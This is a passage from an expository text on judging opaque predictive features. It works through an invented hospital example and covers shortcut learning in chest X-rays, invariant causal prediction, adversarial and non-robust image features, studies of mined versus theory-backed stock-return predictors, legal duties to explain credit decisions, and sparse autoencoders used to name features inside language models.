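D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that kidney function varies somewhat over the day, so the time of a test reflects more than hospital routine. But in a preliminary experiment, a version of the model trained without the time stamps predicted just as well on ordinary test data.

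Agniel, Kohane and Weber found in Boston that the timing of a test often predicts survival better than its result. A likely reason is that staff order tests at unusual times when a patient worries them, so the timing reflects their judgment. If the invented hospital's ordering-times feature works for the same reason, it should stop working wherever staff can't choose when to order tests.

Two of the hospital's wards draw blood from every patient on a fixed schedule. Of the 400 new patients, 100 stayed on those wards, and 15 of them returned. The feature's AUC is 0.50 for these 100 patients and 0.70 for the other 300. The difference is only about two standard deviations, so the hospital should repeat the comparison with more patients, but the result fits the suspicion that the feature depends on staff decisions about testing. If so, the feature may still rank patients well on wards where staff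 order tests freely, but it would be useless in a hospital with fixed schedules. It could also stop working on the wards where it now works if staff began to rely on the score and ordered fewer tests on their own judgment.

Such changes are harder to make to an image. *RoentMod* describes a program that adds signs of one disease to a healthy chest X-ray, so that researchers can see how predictions for other diseases change. In existing models, adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others. Some of these increases may be reasonable, since diseases can occur together or look alike, and deciding which ones are not requires medical knowledge.

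Researchers can also cover part of an image to test whether a network relies on it. *Mask of Truth* reports experiments in which this gave strong evidence that networks relied on irrelevant parts of chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the AUCs showed no sign of a shortcut. If a network relies on the wrong feature within the right part of an image, neither masking nor a map of the regions that influenced the prediction will reveal the mistake.

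### Searching for relations that stay the same

Instead of testing one feature at a time, analysts can search for features whose relation to the outcome is the same everywhere. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed a method for this in 2016, called invariant causal prediction. It needs data from at least two settings, such as two hospitals, and has three steps:

1. For every possible set of features, including the empty set, test whether patients with the same values have the same risk in every setting.
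2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Report only the features that belong to all of those sets.

Suppose the invented hospital, A, compares its records with those of hospital B, which draws blood on a fixed schedule. The example has only two features, each either high or low. The table gives the share of patients who returned.

| Patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15% | 19% |
| Three or more long-term illnesses | 25% | 25% |
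| Fewer long-term illnesses | 10% | 10% |
| High ordering-times value | 22% | 19% |
| Low ordering-times value | 12% | 19% |

The empty set fails because the overall rates differ. The ordering-times feature fails because a high value means a higher risk only in hospital A. The number of illnesses passes, and so does the set of both features if the ordering times add nothing once the number of illnesses is known. The number of illnesses is the only feature in both passing sets, so the method reports only that feature.

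If the method's assumptions hold, everything it reports is a direct cause of the outcome, with a chance of error that the analyst chooses in advance. The central assumption is that the outcome arises from its direct causes in the same way in every setting, though anything else may differ. This would fail if hospital B had a clinic that kept discharged patients from returning, because the same illnesses would carry a lower risk there. The usual justification also requires that nothing unmeasured influences both the features and the outcome. When these conditions fail, often no set passes and the method reports nothing, but the guarantee no longer covers anything it does report.

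The method is also harder to use with machine-made features. Twenty features can form more than a million sets, so the hospital would first have to cut its 2,000 features to a short list. If that list contains two near-copies of a real cause, a set with either copy may pass, so neither copy belongs to every passing set and the method reports neither. If the settings hardly differ, even the empty set passes, and the method reports no features. The method can still help someone with an opaque feature, because it does not require knowing what the feature measures, but somebody has to find settings that differ in the ways that matter.

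### Patterns that people cannot see

A feature may also fail because a tiny change to the input can reverse it. In 2013, researchers at Google made a network classify a school bus as an ostrich by changing the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that much of what networks respond to in such adversarial examples does predict, although many researchers had taken it for noise that the networks had fitted.

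They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, cats and trucks:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a target class and changed the pixels very slightly until the network assigned the photograph to that class. A dog might now count as a cat for the network, though a person would still see a dog.
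3. They labeled the altered photograph with the target class.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on nothing but these altered photographs, nearly all of which looked mislabeled.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

In one version, they chose the target class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, which for example made cat the target for every dog. They also repeated the experiment with a selection of larger photographs from the ImageNet collection. The table shows the accuracy on unaltered photographs.

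| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet selection |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The version with the fixed rule is the better evidence, despite its lower scores, because everything a person can see in its photographs points to the wrong answer. A network that learned what dogs look like would call them cats and be wrong about nearly every real dog. The trained network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have used the invisible patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of the right class. Gabriel Goh found that with random targets, a little of the accuracy may come from visible features that the alterations changed slightly. This doesn't apply to the fixed rule, where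 visible features lower the score.

Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features as follows. Let y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the feature's value for the image x, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if y·f(x) is still positive on average after an opponent makes the small change to each image that lowers y·f(x) the most. A non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robust.

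A made-up example shows how a feature can be both useful and non-robust. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number averages 0.02 standard deviations above the midpoint in dog photographs and 0.02 below it in cat photographs, and that the numbers vary independently. A single number is almost useless for telling dogs from cats, but the sum of all 3,072 classifies 87% of photographs correctly. If an opponent lowers every number in the dog photographs by 0.04 standard deviations, the sum misclassifies 87% of them as cats. Random changes of the same size would have almost no effect, because they would mostly cancel out in the sum.

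Whether a non-robust feature is suitable therefore depends largely on its use. Ordinary variation between photographs may never make it fail, so it can be fine for sorting a private collection. It is a poor choice when somebody gains from making it fail, or when a training process adjusts inputs to change its value.

To remove these features, Ilyas and colleagues built another training set that contained mainly the features used by a network trained to resist such alterations. An ordinary network trained on this set was much harder to fool but somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that this loss is not necessarily bad, since the lower accuracy may be more realistic if we expect networks to recognize images as people do. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on the features they removed, no explanation of it can be both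 meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation that mentions only ears and tails, for example, would leave out part of what produces the predictions.

### Real patterns and artifacts

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that some of the invisible patterns that predict well may be artifacts rather than real properties of dogs and cats that people happen to miss. An artifact is a systematic, repeatable pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. In lens flare, for example, the bright spots in the photograph are not objects in the scene, but they do indicate a strong light near the camera's line of sight.

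Whether an artifact is useful depends on the purpose. Buckner's most detailed example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without removing it. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In a heart recording, it could help someone count beats but would mislead someone who needed the voltage to set a pacemaker. Only people who know what causes the overshoot can tell which use is safe.

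Buckner allows that some of the patterns that neural networks detect and people cannot may be real rather than artifacts. Some birds, similarly, see four basic colors where most people see three, and their plumage has real markings that we cannot perceive. Buckner proposes that researchers sort these features into types and find out which network designs produce each type. This approach has worked before with networks that generate images, which used to leave faint checkerboard patterns in them. Once researchers had traced the patterns to the way the networks enlarge images, they could predict and reduce them.

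In a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Eric Wallace objected that the second network had only copied what the first had learned from correctly labeled photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but answered that only the invisible patterns could have carried that information from the first network to the second. This convincingly defends their claim that the patterns predict, but it does not rule out an artifact, because two networks that process images in similar ways could produce the same one.

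Goh suggested that a non-robust feature might be a blend of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. Buckner compares such blends to "grue" and thinks researchers could treat them as unwanted artifacts. But Ilyas and colleagues point out that blends cannot explain their result. A tiny alteration can change only the fragile part of a blend, and a network trained on that part would learn nothing about real photographs.

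Some alterations fool a network without using any predictive pattern. Preetum Nakkiran constructed such examples, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one trained network. They don't undermine the experiment, but they mean that researchers cannot infer a real feature just because an alteration works. Researchers have to train a second network on the altered images and test whether it learns anything that holds for ordinary ones.

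Buckner recommends separating artifacts from real patterns by triangulation, which means applying many different methods to the same data and giving more credit to features that all of them find. Ilyas and colleagues have some evidence of this sort. They trained five network designs on images altered to fool one of them, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. The patterns are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of a single design. But all five designs are neural networks, and an artifact common to neural networks would pass the same test. Buckner admits that nobody can choose suitably different methods without knowing which differences matter.

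Whether a feature is an artifact hardly matters to someone who only wants to classify more photographs from the same source with the same network, because an artifact predicts as well as any other feature while the camera and the scenes stay the same. It matters when they change the camera or the network, or draw conclusions about animals from what the network detects.

### Failures that only knowledge would suggest looking for

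Testing at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that exists in all of them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the tube. As Zech and colleagues note, a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could then pass tests in many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in new emergency patients, who have no tube yet. The right test is to score the network on X-rays of untreated patients, but a tester would think of this only if they suspected the tube or knew how doctors treat the condition.

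Knowing where the data came from can be enough to show that a feature may fail on other data. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most published Covid studies of its kind took their comparison images from a collection of x-rays of children aged one to five. A network that separated these from x-rays of adults with Covid could have learned to tell children from adults. Finding this problem requires reading the description of the collection, but not understanding the network.

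Sometimes people notice a difference in how data were collected or stored only after a model has used it. Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish X-rays taken with portable machines on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, and it made no errors on 6,254 images. They then looked through the images by hand and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% compared with 33%), so a model could also have used the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

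| Circumstance | Test that can reveal it | What the tester has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital of origin | Patients from a new hospital | Nothing about the feature |
| Random choices in training | Several retrained versions, compared on new data | Nothing about the feature |
| Machines in each department | A separate score for each department | Which department took each image |
| Children in the comparison group | Adults only | How someone assembled the data |
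| Chest tubes | Untreated patients | That the feature may respond to treatment |

Passing some of these tests is limited evidence of passing the others. D'Amour and colleagues ran a dozen stress tests on 100 versions of a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. A version's result on one test was usually a poor predictor of its result on another, unless both tests were designed to probe the same weakness. They conclude that people have to design tests for each application, using what they know about the field.

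The invented hospital has some of this knowledge even though its feature is opaque. The formula uses only the times of laboratory orders, so anything that changes those times could make the feature fail, including staffing, schedules and the software that arrives in January. Knowing that a network reads whole images doesn't narrow the possibilities in this way, because almost anything in the picture could matter. The hospital has no past data on the new software, but it can install the software on one ward in the autumn and compare the feature's performance there with its performance on the other wards before relying on the score anywhere else.

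## Whether predictors with an explanation hold up better

The hospital's tentative explanation for its ordering-times feature is that staff order tests at unusual times for patients who worry them. How much this should raise confidence in the feature is unclear. One way to find out is to compare many predictors, with and without explanations, and see which still predict years later. Researchers in finance have done this with predictors of stock returns.

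### Stock returns with and without a theory

Finance journals have published more than 200 features of companies that predict which shares will do better. For example, companies whose assets have grown quickly tend to have lower returns afterwards. To measure how well a feature predicts, researchers rank companies by it and compute the return from buying shares in the 10% of companies at one end of the ranking and betting against the 10% at the other. If the feature is useless, this return is zero on average.

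In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022), Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann compared published features with ones that software had selected without any theory. They formed 29,315 ratios from each company's market value and 241 accounting entries, such as inventories and long-term debt. Some ratios divide one entry by another, and the rest divide the change in one entry by an earlier value of another. For each of 173 published features, they kept every ratio with a t-statistic (the average return divided by its standard error) above 2 or below −2 over the years the original researchers had studied. Roughly 6,000 ratios passed each time, about four times the 5% that would pass by luck if none were useful.

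Chen and colleagues then found that, after the original study period, the published features kept 53% of their original return and the mined ratios kept 51%. For a feature that had earned 1% a month, the difference is 0.02 percentage points a month.

Chen and colleagues last revised the paper in December 2025, and both figures are still around 50%. In *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, the trader Varma gives the new figures as 56% for published features and 50% to 51% for mined ones, a difference within the margin of error. The mined ratios did better when returns were adjusted for four well-known patterns in the stock market.

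The kind of explanation might matter more than whether there is one. Some researchers argue that a feature identifies risky companies, whose shares must earn more to compensate investors for the risk. That higher return should last even after everyone knows about it. Others argue that investors misprice certain companies, a mistake they could learn to avoid. Chen and colleagues read the original papers and found that researchers explained 34 features by risk and 105 by mispricing, and took no side on another 34. The features explained by risk lost about 66% of their return, compared with 43% for the others. The difference of 23 points has a standard error of 15, so it may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that features explained by risk are lasting predictors.

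More rigorous theory didn't help either. Only 24 of the 173 features had a mathematical model behind them, and only 6 of those models were detailed enough to match to economic data. One of the six explains why companies that own a lot of real estate should earn higher returns, but that feature earned only 0.08% a month between 2005, when the original data end, and 2023. Six models are too few to show that rigor does harm. In the newest version of the paper, only the group whose discoverers took no side shows signs of doing better than mined ratios. Varma puts its advantage at 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the measure.

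### How far the stock market result carries

The mined ratios had no theory behind them, but people could still tell what each one measured, such as the change in inventories divided by total assets. Accountants had also already decided that the underlying quantities, such as inventories and debt, were worth recording. The comparison therefore tests whether it helps to have an explanation of why a feature predicts, but not whether it helps to know what the feature measures, because people knew that for both groups.

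A second experiment shows how much the choice of data matters. Chen and colleagues also built 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, the short codes that identify shares. One portfolio might buy every company whose symbol starts with A and bet against every company whose symbol has T as its second letter. The portfolios that passed the same test earned about zero afterwards. Unlike letters, accounting entries describe a business, so a search among them starts with many real predictors. When the software searched only data from 1963 to 1980, its best ratios concerned investment, the issuing of shares and debt, and inventories, which researchers published work on years or decades later.

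The hospital's ordering-times feature falls between the two. The time of a laboratory order can reflect a patient's condition, but the minute past the hour seems arbitrary, like a letter in a ticker symbol. If the software has combined such inputs through several layers, the success of simple accounting ratios is weak evidence about whether the resulting feature will hold up.

How well features hold up also depends on the period. The best ratios from 1963 to 1980 lost none of their return on average between 1981 and 2004, but earned well under half as much after that. Published features also weakened around 2004, when fast internet connections became common. After Chen and colleagues allowed for a general fall after 2004, they attributed a drop of only 3 points to the end of the original study period, with a standard error of 13. Much of what looks like the failure of individual features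 may therefore be a change in the whole market. On a page headed *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, Chen summarizes a separate study with Ivo Welch that found no excess returns after 2005 once the smallest companies were excluded and the results were corrected for data mining. For someone investing today, explained and mined features may perform equally well mostly because both earn little.

A feature can also become less profitable once investors learn about it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published features. Returns were 26% lower after the original study period and 58% lower after publication. They attribute the 32-point difference to investors who read the research and traded on it. This complicates the comparison, because a good explanation might make a feature more durable but also attract traders who reduce its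 returns. Varma quotes Peter Brown, who helps run the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that strong signals that made sense "would have long-ago been traded out". That could explain why features without a theory did slightly better. It could also be because, as Chen and colleagues suggest, many of those features use past returns, which the mined accounting ratios leave out.

Patients don't trade on the hospital's feature, so the hospital has no reason to expect the feature to lose half its predictive power. The hospital also can't assume that explanations help as little in medicine as they seem to in finance, because knowledge of how the lungs work stays true after a journal publishes it.

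The investment adviser Larry Swedroe responded to an earlier version of the paper by arguing that investors should require an explanation for a predictor but also apply several other criteria. The results fit his view that an explanation is not enough, but they count against his view that one is necessary, because thousands of unexplained ratios kept as much of their return as the published features.

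### Judging one feature by its group

The finance results are averages over many predictors. Someone with a single feature can still use them, through a method called shrinkage. It treats a measured score r as the sum of a lasting part μ and luck ε:

r = μ + ε

Suppose the lasting parts of similar features average m and have variance τ², and the luck has variance σ². If both are roughly normally distributed, the best estimate of a feature's lasting part is

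m + k(r − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The estimate moves the measured score toward the group average. If features in the group really differ a lot and luck has little effect, k is close to 1 and the score hardly moves. If all the differences are luck, as with the ticker symbols, k is 0 and every feature is estimated at the group average.

Each June, Chen and colleagues sorted the accounting ratios into five equal groups by their average return over the past 30 years, then measured each group's return over the next year. The table gives monthly returns in hundredths of a percentage point, with every company weighted equally.

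| Group, by past return | Past 30 years | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −59 | −49 |
| Second | −29 | −19 |
| Third | −13 | −3 |
| Fourth | 0 | 6 |
| Highest | 23 | 17 |

The gap between the lowest and highest groups fell from about 83 to 67, so k was about 0.8. When larger companies were given more weight, it fell from 65 to 27, so k was about 0.4. Someone who had followed the whole group could therefore have predicted quite well how much an individual ratio's score would fall, without knowing why it worked.

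The hospital can do the same. Its ordering-times feature has an AUC of 0.65 on 400 new patients, with a standard error of about 0.04. Suppose the hospital has tested many other machine-made features this way and estimates that their true AUCs average 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Then k = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.36, and the estimate of the feature's true AUC is 0.57 + 0.36 × 0.08, or about 0.60. The test on 400 patients was fair, but most features that score 0.65 on such a test have a true AUC below 0.65.

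An explanation can change this estimate by changing the group the feature belongs to. If features with an explanation had a true average of 0.60 instead of 0.57, the estimate would rise to about 0.62. If explained and unexplained features do equally well on average, as they roughly did in finance, having an explanation does not change the estimate. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that theory in general improves durability only if it leads researchers to features with a larger lasting part.

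They also conclude that the number of candidates doesn't matter. That holds when every feature above a fixed threshold is kept, as they do. About 5% of useless features pass whether there are a thousand or a million, so the share of real features among those that pass depends on the quality of the pool. The earlier warnings about wide searches still apply to the hospital, which kept only its best feature, because the best score that luck can produce rises with the number of candidates.

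The 34 risk explanations also differ in quality, so a particular one may be excellent whatever the group's average. If the hospital knows nothing more about an explanation, it can use that average to decide how much weight to give it. If the hospital tests the explanation and it passes, the feature belongs to a different group, for which finance has no comparable results.

### Do causal features travel better?

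Causal explanations should be especially useful when a feature moves to a new place. If smoking causes a disease in one city, it presumably does so in the next, while a shortcut may not survive the move. Invariant causal prediction relies on this idea. In 2024, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested it in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*

The researchers used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, including predicting hospital readmission among people with diabetes. The data for each task came from several domains, such as different regions or groups of patients, so they could train a model on some domains and test it on another. For each task, they selected the features that influence the outcome according to existing knowledge, and compared models trained on those features with models trained on all the features.

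In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were more accurate than the models that used only causal features, both in the familiar domains and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new domain. Special methods for learning causal relations from several domains did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features. The conclusion held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in their choice of features.

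A feature can have a stable relation to the outcome without causing it. Diabetes causes thirst nearly everywhere, for example, so thirst may help a model predict diabetes in a new city as much as it did in the city where the model was trained. Leaving out all such features discards a lot of information. The recorded causes may also be weak predictors, because many other causes are missing from the data.

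These results don't refute the theory, because it concerns protection against the worst case. Suppose a causal model has an AUC of 0.65 in each of ten new hospitals, while a model with all the features has 0.70 in nine of them and 0.55 in the tenth, where a shortcut has reversed. The full model is better on average (0.685), but anyone who might be in the tenth hospital has reason to prefer the causal one. Nastl and Hardt's tasks contain differences between real groups of people, but apparently few reversals of this kind. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) examines when causal knowledge helps if data are limited.

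For a hospital that expects ordinary differences between wards, the evidence favors keeping features that predict well even if they are not causes. But an average over 16 tasks is a poor guide when the hospital expects a change that directly affects the feature, such as the new ordering software in January. In that case, it helps to know what produces the feature's values.

### Whether testing is enough

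The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should care more about whether a system's accuracy has held up in careful tests than about whether anyone can explain it. He gave the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about 70 years before anyone found out how it relieves pain. Medical explanations are also often wrong, and acting on them can do harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die, so it was plausible that suppressing them would save lives. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

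The statistician Leo Breiman made a related argument in 2001. When analysts fit a simple model and interpret its coefficients, their conclusions are about the model. If the model predicts poorly, those conclusions may have little to do with the world. Readable models can also give conflicting explanations. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 candidate features for a regression, and many of these regressions may fit almost equally well while differing on which features matter. A hospital that picks one of them has no particular reason to believe its explanation over the others.

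Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma put this position in philosophical terms in 2021. According to Doboszewski and Elder, Durán and Jongsma hold that people are justified in believing the results of an AI system if it is a reliable process, one that "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results". This doesn't require anyone to understand the process, but someone has to establish that it is reliable for a stated range of conditions, which can be difficult. In Doboszewski and Elder's example, astronomers might train a neural network on simulated images of the black hole at the center of our galaxy. The simulations don't fully match what astronomers observe, and nobody is sure why. If the astronomers then test the network on more simulated images, it can pass every test and still reproduce the simulations' mistakes. Doboszewski and Elder think this problem comes from the simulations and would remain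 even if the network were easy to understand.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite view for high-stakes decisions. In 2019, she argued that people should use models simple enough to read instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. An explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it, but one that sometimes disagrees is wrong about the model in cases the user can't identify. Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns. In her best-known example, a model with three short rules about age, sex and the number of previous offenses predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a program courts use to predict reoffending.

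In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case from the 1990s in which reading a model exposed a dangerous rule. Researchers were predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One readable model contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors immediately recognized that hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment had kept many of them alive. The rule was accurate for past patients and would have passed any test on held-out data. But if hospitals had used it to send patients with asthma home, those patients would have lost the care that made the rule true. The researchers chose not to use a neural network that had predicted better, because it might have learned the same rule, and perhaps others that nobody would notice.

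I think this case is a stronger argument for readable features than Rudin's comparison of accuracy.

When a hospital uses a feature in a way that changes the conditions under which it predicted well, tests on past patients don't cover the new conditions. A trial would, but someone has to suspect a problem before they know what the trial should look for. If the hospital only ranks next month's patients and treats them as before, the tests do cover the conditions, and London's position is more convincing.

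In a 2021 article on health care, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accepted much of the case against explaining black boxes afterwards, but drew a different conclusion from Rudin's. They argued that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient. For example, if a map of the regions that influenced a prediction highlights a diseased area, a doctor will tend to assume that the network detected the disease, but the map can't show whether it did. They recommended testing models thoroughly on varied groups of patients instead of relying on such explanations for reassurance.

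### Accurate information that earns unjustified trust

An explanation can also raise people's trust without helping them judge the model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested this with a deliberately terrible model. Its only rule for predicting whether law graduates will pass the bar exam is that Black men fail and everyone else passes. Because most candidates in the data passed, the model is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8% of the time.

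Each of 83 participants saw the model's predictions for eight candidates and judged whether each candidate would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction, and basic information about who had built the model. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate's grades and other characteristics with everyone else's, and the real exam results of three similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule.

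No participant worked out the rule. Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. They also reported more trust in it than the group with the least information. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups, but both groups with extra information rated the model as fairer across race.

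The study is small, and Correll and colleagues designed the information to mislead, so it doesn't show that honest explanations have the same effect. One sentence stating the rule would presumably have turned most participants against the model. But the study does show that people's satisfaction with an explanation is poor evidence for the model. If the hospital's doctors feel more comfortable with the ordering-times feature after seeing a page of charts about it, their comfort is evidence that the charts are reassuring, not that the feature is reliable. A better check is whether the explanation would have looked different if the feature were bad.

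### Reasons owed to a person

An explanation can be evidence that a feature will keep working, but people may also be owed one because a decision affects them. Someone who is refused a loan may want to correct a mistake in their records, dispute the decision, or know what to change before applying again. Citing a high AUC doesn't help them do any of these things, even if the AUC is trustworthy.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or tell them they can ask for those reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But the official commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender must name the factor it actually used, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see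 what that has to do with repaying a loan.

The duty therefore concerns what a feature measures much more than why it predicts. A lender could use the age of the car without any theory of why it matters. A machine-made ratio of payment gaps to the spread of payment times is harder to use, because naming the formula would tell the applicant almost nothing. The lender could try to trace the score back to the original columns, but it must still give the real reasons.

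European law requires more: under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This applies to certain high-risk systems, including most that assess creditworthiness, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act takes effect in stages, so a lender has to check which duties currently apply to its system.

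Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, and data protection law often does. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her personal data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The hospital's formula for its ordering-times feature would not meet that standard either.

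Meeting these duties is not evidence that a feature predicts well. A lender can give a truthful, readable reason for a decision based on a feature with no predictive value, and the applicant may be the first to notice that the reason makes no sense.

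## Naming features inside a neural network and checking the names

The formula for the hospital's ordering-times feature fits on one line. Suppose the hospital also runs its discharge notes through a language model and finds a direction in the model's activations that predicts readmission. The formula for this direction would have thousands of terms, one for each activation, and a doctor would learn nothing from reading it. Researchers have therefore built software that describes such features in plain English. A true description explains what the feature measures, but a description can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss.

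### Why single activations are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. One of these numbers is often called a neuron, and looking at the texts for which it is high usually doesn't show what the model represents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) points out that most neurons are active in contexts that can have little to do with one another.

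The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has activations, by giving each feature its own direction. A made-up network with two activations could represent three topics like this:

| Topic of the text | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | 0 | 1 |
| Football | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The first activation responds to hospitals and football, and the second to cooking and football, so neither has a single meaning. Together they still identify the topic if each text has only one. But a text about hospital food might produce 0.6 times the hospital direction plus 0.8 times the cooking direction, which gives the same two activations as a text about football. The scheme therefore works only if few features are active at once.

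### Probes and sparse autoencoders

If someone has labeled examples of a property, they can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. The most common kind is a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b))

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and p is the estimated probability that the text has the property. Training sets the weights and b. A football probe for the made-up network could have weights of 12 and 16 and b = −18. For a football text, the sum is 12 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.8 − 18 = 2, so p is 0.88. For a cooking text, the sum is −2 and p is 0.12. For a text about hospitals, p is close to 0.

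A probe is named after a property that somebody chose in advance, but the name may be wrong. If every football text in the training data reports a score, a probe meant to detect football may have learned to detect scores instead.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without labels. Its encoder turns the list of activations x into a longer list z, in which most values are zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

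z = max(0, Wx + c)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ)

Each zⱼ is the value of one SAE feature, and dⱼ is that feature's direction. Training chooses W, c, b and the directions to make the average loss small. The first part of the loss measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations. The second part is the same penalty the lasso uses, which pushes most of the values to zero. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest values.

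For the made-up network, the following SAE would work:

| SAE feature | Encoder, with negative results set to 0 | Direction | Value for a football text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | x₁ − x₂ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Cooking | x₂ − 2x₁ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Football | 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |

The decoder multiplies the football direction by 1 and gets back (0.6, 0.8) exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. An SAE could instead rebuild these activations from 0.6 of hospitals and 0.8 of cooking, but the loss would be 0.14, so training favors using the football feature alone. That is correct when the input is about football, but wrong when it is about hospital food. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so it can't show which features the network was using.

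Real SAEs are much larger. One for Gemma-2-2B might have 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active for any given token. The features have numbers but no names, so at this stage they are all opaque.

### How software writes a name and scores it

Paulo and colleagues name features automatically in three steps:

1. They run a language model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each SAE feature is active.
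2. For each feature, they show another language model 40 short excerpts in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description.
3. They give only the description to a third model, the scorer, along with new excerpts, and ask it to predict in which of them the feature is active.

One feature, active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", was described as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of describing a million features at $200.

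The third step measures fidelity, meaning how well the description predicts when the feature is active. In one version, detection, the scorer uses the description to predict whether the feature is active in a whole excerpt. In another, fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the scorer checks whether the marks fit the description. In simulation, the oldest version, the scorer estimates the feature's value at every token, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the true values.

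A feature's description must be tested on excerpts that weren't used to write it, for the same reason that a predictive model must be tested on held-out patients. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early procedure in which GPT-4 wrote the description from five of a feature's strongest excerpts and another model was tested on different ones. But *Jumping Ahead* (2024) scored descriptions on the same passages used to write them.

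### Too narrow, too broad, or true only of the strongest cases

A description of a feature can be too narrow, which lowers recall, or too broad, which lowers precision. Recall is the share of excerpts in which the feature is active that the scorer, using the description, correctly identifies as active. Precision is the share of excerpts the scorer identifies as active in which the feature is in fact active.

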